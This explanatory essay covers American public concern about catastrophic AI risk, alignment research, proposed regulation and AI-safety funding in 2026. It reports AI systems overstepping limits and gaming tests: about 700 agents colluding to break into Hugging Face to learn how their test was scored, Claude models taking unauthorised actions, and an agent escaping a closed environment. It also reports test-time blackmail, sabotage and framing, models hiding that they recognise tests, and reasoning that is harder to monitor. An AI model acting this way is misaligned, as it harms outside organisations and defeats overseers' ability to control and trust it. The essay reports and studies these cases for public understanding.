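Nobody has died in an AI catastrophe, so campaigners trying to prevent one have no survivors or bereaved families to speak for them. Most Americans are still concerned. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of adults surveyed in late September 2026 were very concerned (38 per cent) or somewhat concerned (35 per cent) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A quarter had little or no concern.

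### How much people dread AI

That autumn's pollsters did not use the psychometric scales on which nuclear power scored so badly in the 1970s, so AI's place on them can only be inferred. AI seems to do badly on two parts of dread, catastrophic potential and lack of control. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a Chicago research institute, found that about 8 in 10 adults consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The leaders of AI companies have the most control over it now, and 74 per cent of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll had little or no trust in them. Ron Theusch, a truck driver interviewed for Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), brought up the film *Terminator* and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

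Many people choose to use AI every day, unlike nuclear power, and hazards that people face voluntarily usually score lower on dread. But using AI doesn't seem to reassure them. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), half of Americans described themselves as worried about AI, as did 48 per cent of daily users. Choosing to use a chatbot gives people no control over whether a company builds a dangerous one. AI would probably also score high on the "unknown" factor, because it is new, its worst effects would come later, and even its developers understand its inner workings poorly.

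As with other hazards that people dread, support for strict regulation is high. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed it. AP-NORC found that 64 per cent of adults think AI is developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The share was 76 per cent among Democrats and 54 per cent among Republicans.

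Far fewer people want to halt AI development. When Quinnipiac offered four options for its pace, 30 per cent chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent chose slowing down. So at least a fifth of the people who were very concerned about human survival must have chosen something milder than a halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a September poll, also reports that most Americans worry about AI models harming people on their own initiative but would rather slow development than stop it.

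### How AI ranks among voters' concerns

Before the US congressional elections of November 2026, pollsters asked voters about AI in several ways. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) and *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) report different questions from the same AP-NORC survey. Pew Research Center (2026) let people answer in their own words. *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (Punchbowl News, 2026) asked senior congressional staff to guess what mattered most to voters.

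| Question | Leading answer | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Which issues are among the most important in your vote? (October) | The economy, 85% | 35% |
| What should be a high priority for the next Congress? (October) | Lowering the cost of living, about 80% | New AI laws, about 40% |
| Which one issue should candidates talk about? (July) | The economy, 29% | Under 4% |
| Which three issues will matter most to voters? (staff, spring) | The cost of living, 93% | 6%, including data centres |

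Over a third of voters included AI when they could choose as many issues as they liked, but hardly anyone put it first. The war with Iran also ranked well above it, and *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, healthcare and the war as the leading issues in a Gallup poll. A politician who ignored AI would therefore have lost few votes. The surveys from July and the spring may understate AI's importance by the autumn, when it was in the news much more.

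AI is unusual in that neither party has established itself as the one people trust to handle it. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked which party people trusted more on 13 issues. On AI, 49 per cent answered "neither", the highest share for any issue, followed by corruption at 41 per cent. Politicians could compete for credit on AI, as Nixon and Muskie did on clean air, particularly as majorities in both parties think it is developing too fast. But a candidate could seek that credit by addressing any of AI's many harms, and need not choose catastrophic risk.

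### Which harms people have in mind

More of Quinnipiac's respondents were concerned about people using AI to harm humanity (52 per cent) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33 per cent). The answers suggest that people find it easier to worry about a malicious person than about a machine, which fits Friedman's finding that people give priority to harms they consider unfair. They don't show that people dismiss the extreme risks, because both can lead to catastrophe.

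Many people are thinking of a more ordinary risk, the loss of jobs. Gallup (2026) found that 79 per cent of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 per cent in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 62 to 75 per cent. Theusch mentioned *Terminator*, but he worried mainly that self-driving trucks would take his job. About as many people want the government to protect workers as want it to keep AI under human control.

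The most local complaint is about data centres. Seventy-two per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents opposed one in their community, and Gallup found that 30 per cent of registered voters considered data-centre construction extremely important to their vote. Concern about AI's effect on the environment has also grown over the past year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). Desjardins and Anderson, in *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, describe candidates hurrying to shape policy on an issue that seemed to unite voters.

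Like a waste dump, a data centre is a physical site with neighbours, and it also has an electricity bill. It may be reasonable for the people who live beside it to block it, but this does little about catastrophic risk from AI if the company builds the same centre in the next state. Enough local refusals could slow AI development as a whole, which some campaigners would welcome. That would still be an indirect way to make AI safer, because the hazard depends on which AI systems the computers run and how well those systems have been tested.

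### Victims with names

The people AI has visibly harmed are mostly chatbot users and their families. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide and discouraged him from seeking help, which OpenAI disputes. The estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her in 2025, alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusion that she was plotting against him.

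By October 2026 OpenAI faced more than a dozen private suits of this kind, and eight state attorneys general had joined Florida in suing it, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) in Tech Policy Press. The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

These are allegations, and it is hard to establish cause in a single case, because some people who use chatbots would have become ill or died by suicide anyway. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. With about 800 million users, that was 1.2 million people a week. The figure doesn't show whether ChatGPT helped or harmed them, and regulators would learn more from a careful study of that question than from any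 lawsuit. But statistics don't provide witnesses like Garcia and Raine's father, who testified to the Senate.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

During a test of their hacking ability in July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluation group METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot".

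Researchers who worry about loss of control had long predicted this sort of behaviour, in which a system given a narrow task breaks rules and gains unauthorised access because this helps with the task. The agents also cooperated with each other and attacked an outside organisation. But they were seeking information about a test, apparently with no wider aim, and investigators could reconstruct what they had done. The break-in is good evidence that developers can temporarily lose control of capable agents, but much weaker evidence about whether people could lose control permanently.

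The July break-in at Hugging Face killed no one, and its effect on public opinion is hard to find. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported in March that 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than in April 2025. In September, two months after the break-in, the figure was 53 per cent, so most of the souring on AI came before it. The question is a poor measure of the break-in's effect, since few people's daily lives involve Hugging Face, and fear of autonomous agents may have risen without changing the answers.

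California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. An incident with no human victims can evidently still lead to legal action. Nine states had sued over chatbots by then, but the comparison is crude because consumer law gives an attorney general an obvious way to act for residents who have been harmed.

### Do the two concerns compete?

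Some critics of the catastrophe debate say it distracts people from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three experiments with 10,800 participants. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present effects on society or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present harms. Participants were much more worried about present harms throughout.

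AP-NORC's figures also suggest that people can worry about several harms from AI at once. About 80 per cent of adults want the government to protect workers and about 80 per cent want it to keep AI under human control, so at least about 60 per cent must want both.

However, Hoes and Gilardi measured what people felt just after reading a headline, not how legislatures and regulators divide their limited time and staff. They also tested whether talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present victims. For catastrophic AI risk, the more likely problem is the reverse, that named victims will draw laws and money towards chatbots. Nobody seems to have measured this effect. The 1962 drug law suggests one way that victims could shape legislation without reducing total effort, since Congress used the thalidomide victims to pass a bill that was already prepared.

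How much this matters depends on whether the harms share a remedy. Age checks and parental controls may protect teenagers, but they would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Independent testing before release, or liability for skipping it, could help with both problems, although testers would have to look for different faults. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because the model had become too flattering, which was a failure of alignment in that the system was not doing what its developers intended. The Raine family alleges that OpenAI cut short its safety tests to release a model before a competitor did. Campaigners who want the deaths to lead to protection against catastrophe would do best to concentrate on measures that address both kinds of harm.

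### Whether the hazard exists

The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work that led to modern AI. Hinton has estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction within thirty years. LeCun thinks such fears are nonsense. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which has more than 100 contributing experts and the backing of more than 30 countries. Its 2026 edition, published in February, five months before the break-in, says that loss of control deserves study but that experts differ widely on how likely it is. It also says that systems of the time showed early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but not enough to cause it.

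Few surveyed experts side with LeCun. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5 per cent. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave such outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance.

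The exact numbers are not reliable. Grace and colleagues asked a separate group how likely the same outcome was to result from humans failing to control AI, and the median was 10 per cent. This was higher than the median for the outcome from any AI-related cause, although the narrower event can't be more likely. Most of the researchers they invited did not reply, and those who did answered in 2023, when AI agents could do very little. Still, the survey establishes that worry about catastrophe is common among people who build AI. About 70 per cent of respondents also wanted AI safety research to have more priority, so many agreed on where more effort should go even though they disagreed about the odds of catastrophe.

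When a hazard has never happened, it is hard to separate whether it exists from how large it is. Scientists could measure whether ozone over Antarctica had fallen, but saying that catastrophic risk from AI "exists" can only mean that its probability is too high to ignore, and people set that threshold differently.

### How soon and how likely

Forecasts of when AI will become powerful enough to be catastrophic vary by decades. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) when AI would outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. They answered in April and May, before the break-in and before a run of striking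 results in the autumn. Many people at AI companies expect something similar much sooner.

An earlier project by the same institute, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to read and argue for eight weeks. The discussion hardly moved either side. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. But over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI, against 40 per cent for the worried group. Much of the disagreement seems to be about how soon AI might cause such harm, though the broader definition may partly explain why the gap is smaller over the longer period.

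The two estimates for 2100 differ by a factor of more than 160, but this matters less for policy than it appears to. The invented programme, which costs $10 billion and halves the chance of a disaster that kills a billion people, would cost $100 per expected death averted at the worried group's estimate and about $17,000 at the sceptics'. Even the second figure is far below the roughly $700,000 for controls on CFCs. These sceptics should therefore want the programme too, unless they doubt that it would work. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in a million could reasonably oppose it.

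### What to do about it

Experts seem to disagree most about whether such a programme would work. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt measures that prove useless, while those that wait may act too late.

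In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a position that doesn't fit the usual division between believers and sceptics. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. They expect AI's effects to be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by what AI can do. They mainly recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence.

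People can support resilience without agreeing on the size of the danger, an advantage the biologists at Asilomar would have recognised. More secure software is worth having whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign government or a group of AI agents. Someone who expects AI to become much more capable than its opponents will doubt that such defences can hold for long, and would put more money into alignment or limits on development. Unlike the biologists, believers and sceptics about AI risk have not agreed on an experiment whose result both would accept.

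## Is there a fix for AI risk, and who wants limits?

Sarewitz and Nelson's three rules for a technological fix do not depend on how likely a disaster is, so both people who believe AI could cause one and people who doubt it can apply them. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, and crude methods already work for some of today's failures. Its success is much harder to judge, because nobody can yet establish before release that a system is safe.

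### What alignment would fix

If developers could reliably align an AI system, every copy would contain the fix, as every dose of a vaccine does. A vaccine also protects the people who take it from neighbours who refused it, but an aligned system gives little protection from another company's misaligned one unless people use it for defence.

Alignment also solves only part of the problem of misuse. A system that does what its user wants would help a user who wants to attack a power grid. Developers therefore have to train it to refuse some requests, and people who can download and modify a model may be able to undo that training. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, also warn that even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is "vastly beyond our understanding" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*).

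Misalignment may also have several causes, as cancer does. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) traced one kind of misbehaviour to a gap in the training of Anthropic's Claude models. Older models learned good behaviour almost entirely from conversations. When a test gave them email and other tools, they tended to fall back on patterns from the general text used in their initial training, which includes science fiction about treacherous machines. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude.

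Other failures had different causes. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported four incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems or the live internet during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to lax security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Kutasov and colleagues do not think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

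### A working core for today's failures

Kutasov and colleagues tested several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Before the remedies, it did so 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also gave good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

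In the best training examples, which looked quite different from the test, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. These examples worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples but contained only about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues think that teaching the principles behind good behaviour, as well as the behaviour itself, helped.

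Other researchers have also influenced how training carries over to new situations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a step before the usual alignment training, in which they trained models on documents about the rules the models were supposed to follow. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents were used in that earlier step.

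AI can now do some of this research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. The agents searched the literature, proposed a remedy, trained a model for about half an hour and tried again. The agents' best methods reduced all ten problems and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also beat methods from 28 experienced researchers, though the researchers had at most eight hours.

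Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, was gloomier that December. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious training carried over badly. They worked mostly with small and medium-sized models and had no systematic evidence about larger ones. Developers have methods they can improve, but they can't assume that what worked on one model will work on the next.

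There is no working core for AI far more capable than its supervisors. Kutasov and colleagues call this an unsolved problem. Chen and colleagues chose failures that a benchmark can detect, because on harder tasks people might approve a bad answer without noticing. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that he considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. By Sarewitz and Nelson's standards, work on those future systems is still long-term exploration.

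### Can anyone tell before release?

Test scores can improve without the model becoming much safer. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly on cases resembling the blackmail test, and it hardly ever blackmailed anyone in that test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the broader methods. Kutasov and colleagues call training on the test risky because it hides misalignment without removing much of it.

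Even a perfect score leaves room for rare failures. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. If the tests resemble real use, that rate would mean 3,000 failures in every 10 million tasks, which a model might handle in a day. Most failures would do little harm, but a single one might be enough to cause a catastrophe. When Anthropic announced Chen and colleagues' results in *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), it said that researchers can now measure common failures but that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging".

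A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a test without mentioning this in its output, as reported in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They used two AI models to interpret its internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers. One model turns the numbers into a written description, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. If the second model succeeds, the description must have preserved much of the information. The description could still mislead a human reader, because the training doesn't directly reward truthfulness, only accurate reconstruction.

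Such tools matter more as written reasoning becomes less informative. Many models write out intermediate steps before answering, and developers read these steps to look for bad intentions. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor.

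Anthropic already uses monitors that translate a model's internal activity into text. They can be useful before anyone solves alignment, because they only have to catch misbehaviour in time for someone to stop it. Researchers can also test them by training a misaligned model and checking whether an investigator finds the fault. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their tool helped investigators do this. But Lindsey's team does not consider the monitors reliable enough to be a main line of defence. It has also largely given up trying to explain models completely, at least for now. According to Smith, Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A complete explanation would have been the most direct way to check a model before release.

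Unlike HIV vaccine researchers, alignment researchers can quickly test thousands of versions without hurting anyone, but they cannot test this way for the catastrophic failures they most need to prevent.

### Rules, audits and pauses

Policy can reduce the hazard while that research continues. Most proposals under discussion in late 2026 come from AI companies or from researchers who think the companies ask for too little.

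| Measure | How it would help | What is hard to check | Closest working version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Find dangers the company missed or hid | Whether the tests catch rare failures | Supervisors inside banks |
| Incident reports | Turn small failures into warnings | What companies leave out | Aviation safety reports |
| Waiting periods between models | Give safety work time to catch up | Which models are advanced enough to count | Anthropic's 14-day trial |
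| Limits on capability | Keep the most dangerous systems from existing | Where the danger begins | None |

Audits and incident reports are the easiest to introduce because other industries have versions of them. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that developers report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to the developer, according to The Decoder. A company might choose the most lenient evaluator, so the proposal includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators. But evaluators rely on the same imperfect tests as developers, so audits are better at revealing that a company broke its promises than at establishing that a model is safe. Audits reduce the hazard only if someone has the power to act on the findings.

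Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. This would slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled the effect for the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts. If the wait applied to every model improvement from January 2027, full automation of AI research would come about two months later in the median case. Automation of nearly all office work would come three and a half to five months later. Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain.

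Delay helps only if researchers can use the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the failures that matter, but that current models are a "gold mine" of evidence. That seems right, given how much Kutasov, Chen and their colleagues learned from real models. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By Lifland's figures, the proposed waiting period would add a fraction of that, so the government agency in charge would have to lengthen it considerably.

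OpenAI wants to limit how capable AI can become relative to people and require companies to prove they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between four equally likely options.

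Perplexity is attractive as a legal standard because it is easy to calculate before release, but it measures only how well a model predicts. Danger also depends on safeguards, later training, access to tools and how many copies work together. Perplexity would not reflect the number of agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face, for example. OpenAI says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is a better criterion but much harder to measure. Its proposal does not specify a first limit, an inspector or a penalty.

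Amodei would let the government block a model that becomes dangerously capable without matching improvements in safety. Lifland supports giving the government this power but expects its judgements to be contested, because nobody can measure the risk well. He prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors could check compliance with the cap without first agreeing on how dangerous a model is.

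The simplest option is a temporary ban on making frontier models more capable. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could impose one with almost no preparation. Lifland would do so as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The two disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. The United States might manage with its own laws and its existing lead if alignment takes a year or two, but it would probably need a treaty if alignment takes ten.

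### The appeals of September and November

Amodei published his first essay on 12 September 2026. He argued for slowing down because AI was speeding up its own development and because the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what misaligned agents might attempt. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He asked companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and democratic countries to set common limits and seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators that access, which it could do alone.

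*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman agreed within hours and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis backed the general direction. Some of them had already been moving this way. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the position Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, took a few days earlier, that OpenAI would hold back when necessary but could not solve the problem alone.

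On 30 November the companies appealed again. Amodei set out principles for a law, including mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and the waiting period. Altman and Brockman published their proposal for capability limits. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global agreement that humans must always control AI, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was no way forward without regulation. VandeHei and Allen observe that the September appeals had produced a voluntary accord at the White House but no new laws or real enforcement.

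The industry is divided over whether to slow AI development. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) says that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown, and that some technology leaders resented the idea that their companies could not ensure safety by themselves. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. President Trump also resisted slowing down. His administration titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and that December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

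David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of assessments and audits, but the many businesses building small custom models cannot. In a hypothetical example, compliance costs of $10 million a year would equal 0.02% of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up with revenue of $20 million.

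Amodei's rules are for frontier companies, so they would not apply to most small developers. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that users can download and strip of safeguards. Exempting these models leaves a gap in the law, but including them would impose much of the burden that Sacks describes.

### What the companies' motives might be

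Companies often seek regulation to gain a single national standard or protection from lawsuits, and Amodei's proposal fits both motives badly. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a company that complies with the law should remain fully liable for harm it causes through carelessness. A company mainly seeking legal protection would ask for compliance to reduce its liability.

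Advantage over rivals is harder to rule out as a motive. A waiting period should most hurt companies whose AI already does much of their research, such as Anthropic. But strict rules could make it harder for newcomers to catch up, and Anthropic supports tighter limits on chip sales to China, which would hold back Chinese competitors. Musk's support is just as hard to interpret. He sells computing capacity to Anthropic, so a slowdown might cost him sales, but it would help his own AI company catch up.

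Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic called for slower development in June, days after reportedly filing confidentially to sell shares to the public. A reputation for safety might attract investors. But Anthropic completed the sale in November, raising $81 billion, and announced costly restrictions 11 days after trading began. If the warnings had been only a way to sell shares, Anthropic could have stopped making them after the sale.

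Actions that cost a company money are better evidence than essays. Amodei says that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that no incident prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. Nolan (2026) adds in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. The 14-day waiting period is Anthropic's trial of the longer one it wants the law to require.

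Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, which suggests that investors did not think the delay would hurt profits much. They may have expected it to reassure customers or make favourable regulation more likely. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Both can be right, because a company can give up much of its lead while barely delaying when somebody builds dangerous AI. This is the best argument for a rule that binds everyone.

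OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a closed environment. The pause was probably expensive, but it also protected the company from a second embarrassing incident two months after the first. OpenAI opposed a California safety bill in 2024 but now says it supports state laws that improve AI safety. Brockman, who co-wrote the November appeal, is also one of the largest donors to a political committee that opposes much state regulation of AI.

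Employees' views deserve some weight because many own shares and would lose money if their company stopped. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. Concern about the hazard is probably real at both companies, but their leaders also want to keep building AI and stay ahead. Mowshowitz, who wants stronger limits, thinks Anthropic only sometimes puts its principles ahead of its short-term interests.

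### Who campaigns, and for what

The largest early sums in the 2026 American elections came from people who oppose strict state rules. In August 2025, investors and AI executives founded Leading the Future, a political committee that favours a single national framework over separate state laws. It raised about $125 million by the end of the year, and its main donors included Brockman, his wife, Anna, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Meta committed a further $65 million to state elections through its own committees. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group led by two former members of Congress that supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

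Industry opponents of rules therefore had several times as much money as supporters at that stage, but one of the leading AI companies was funding the supporters. This is unusual so early in a hazard's history, and it leaves a group that wants to regulate AI companies dependent on one of them for money.

Democrats won the congressional elections in November, and Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington shifts. The election result is weak evidence of what voters want done about AI, since few of them considered it the most important issue. Political committees with a narrow interest also often advertise on other subjects, so even a victory for a candidate they supported may have nothing to do with that candidate's views on AI.

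Safety groups are the campaigners most clearly concerned with catastrophe, and many of them now oppose Anthropic. In November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, coordinated a statement that Anthropic is not a safe AI company. On the day the company's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety in September, spoke to them. According to Berkowitz, his resignation had already helped bring the issue to public attention. Coxon is about the closest this cause has to a witness, although he can only describe harm he fears.

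Labour unions have far more members than the safety groups, but their aims are different. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, have pressed California to require a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks, and film and television writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Requiring a driver protects a job and perhaps other road users, but it does not affect which models AI laboratories train. Unions could become useful allies on measures such as whistleblower protection, which Anthropic's June proposal also included.

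Opponents of data centres are the most local group and may be the most effective at stopping something. In December 2025 more than 230 environmental organisations asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres, mainly because of how much electricity and water the centres use. A company could satisfy most of these opponents by paying for its own clean power and using less water, without making the AI it trains any safer.

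These groups can work together when they all want to keep the same option open. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, after objections from unions, child-safety campaigners, state officials and AI safety groups. They all wanted states to remain free to regulate AI and did not have to agree on which danger states should tackle first.

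## What has concern about AI produced so far?

California and New York were able to pass laws on catastrophic risk from AI because the Senate refused to stop states from regulating it, but Congress has passed no such law. Donors have sharply increased their spending on AI safety, a broad term for work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

### Money and people

*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online guide for people seeking grants, lists 11 funders that together gave about $550 million in 2025 and are expected to give $1.8 billion in 2026.

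| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | A post by a member of its staff |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Giving in the first half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A guess at AI safety's share of a $1 billion plan |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A job advertisement |
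| Seven others | About $60 million | About $80 million | Mostly announcements and guesses |

The expected total for 2026 could easily be a few hundred million dollars too high. Longview directed $177 million in the first half of the year and may not have kept up that pace. The list may also count a grant twice when one funder gives to another, and the OpenAI Foundation's programme covers biosecurity and AI's effect on young people as well as the safety of AI models. But even half the expected total would be well above the 2025 figure.

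Public concern may explain little of the increase. The bulletin notes that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders have been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence has not yet brought in much money from newly persuaded donors. Long-standing donors may be giving more because they think time is short, or because their investments in AI have made them richer.

Governments spend much less. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, has had a budget of about £66 million a year. In 2024 Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, and Congress gave the American one about $10 million. *Safety Research & Resources*, an online reference work, puts the total for government programmes at about $160 million a year.

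The same source estimates that the number of full-time-equivalent safety researchers grew from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. It is not very reliable, since it also says that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) spent only about $10 million a year on the subject. Any count involves guesswork. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) relies on guesses about what share of each organisation's staff worked on safety, and one reader thought its total was much too low.

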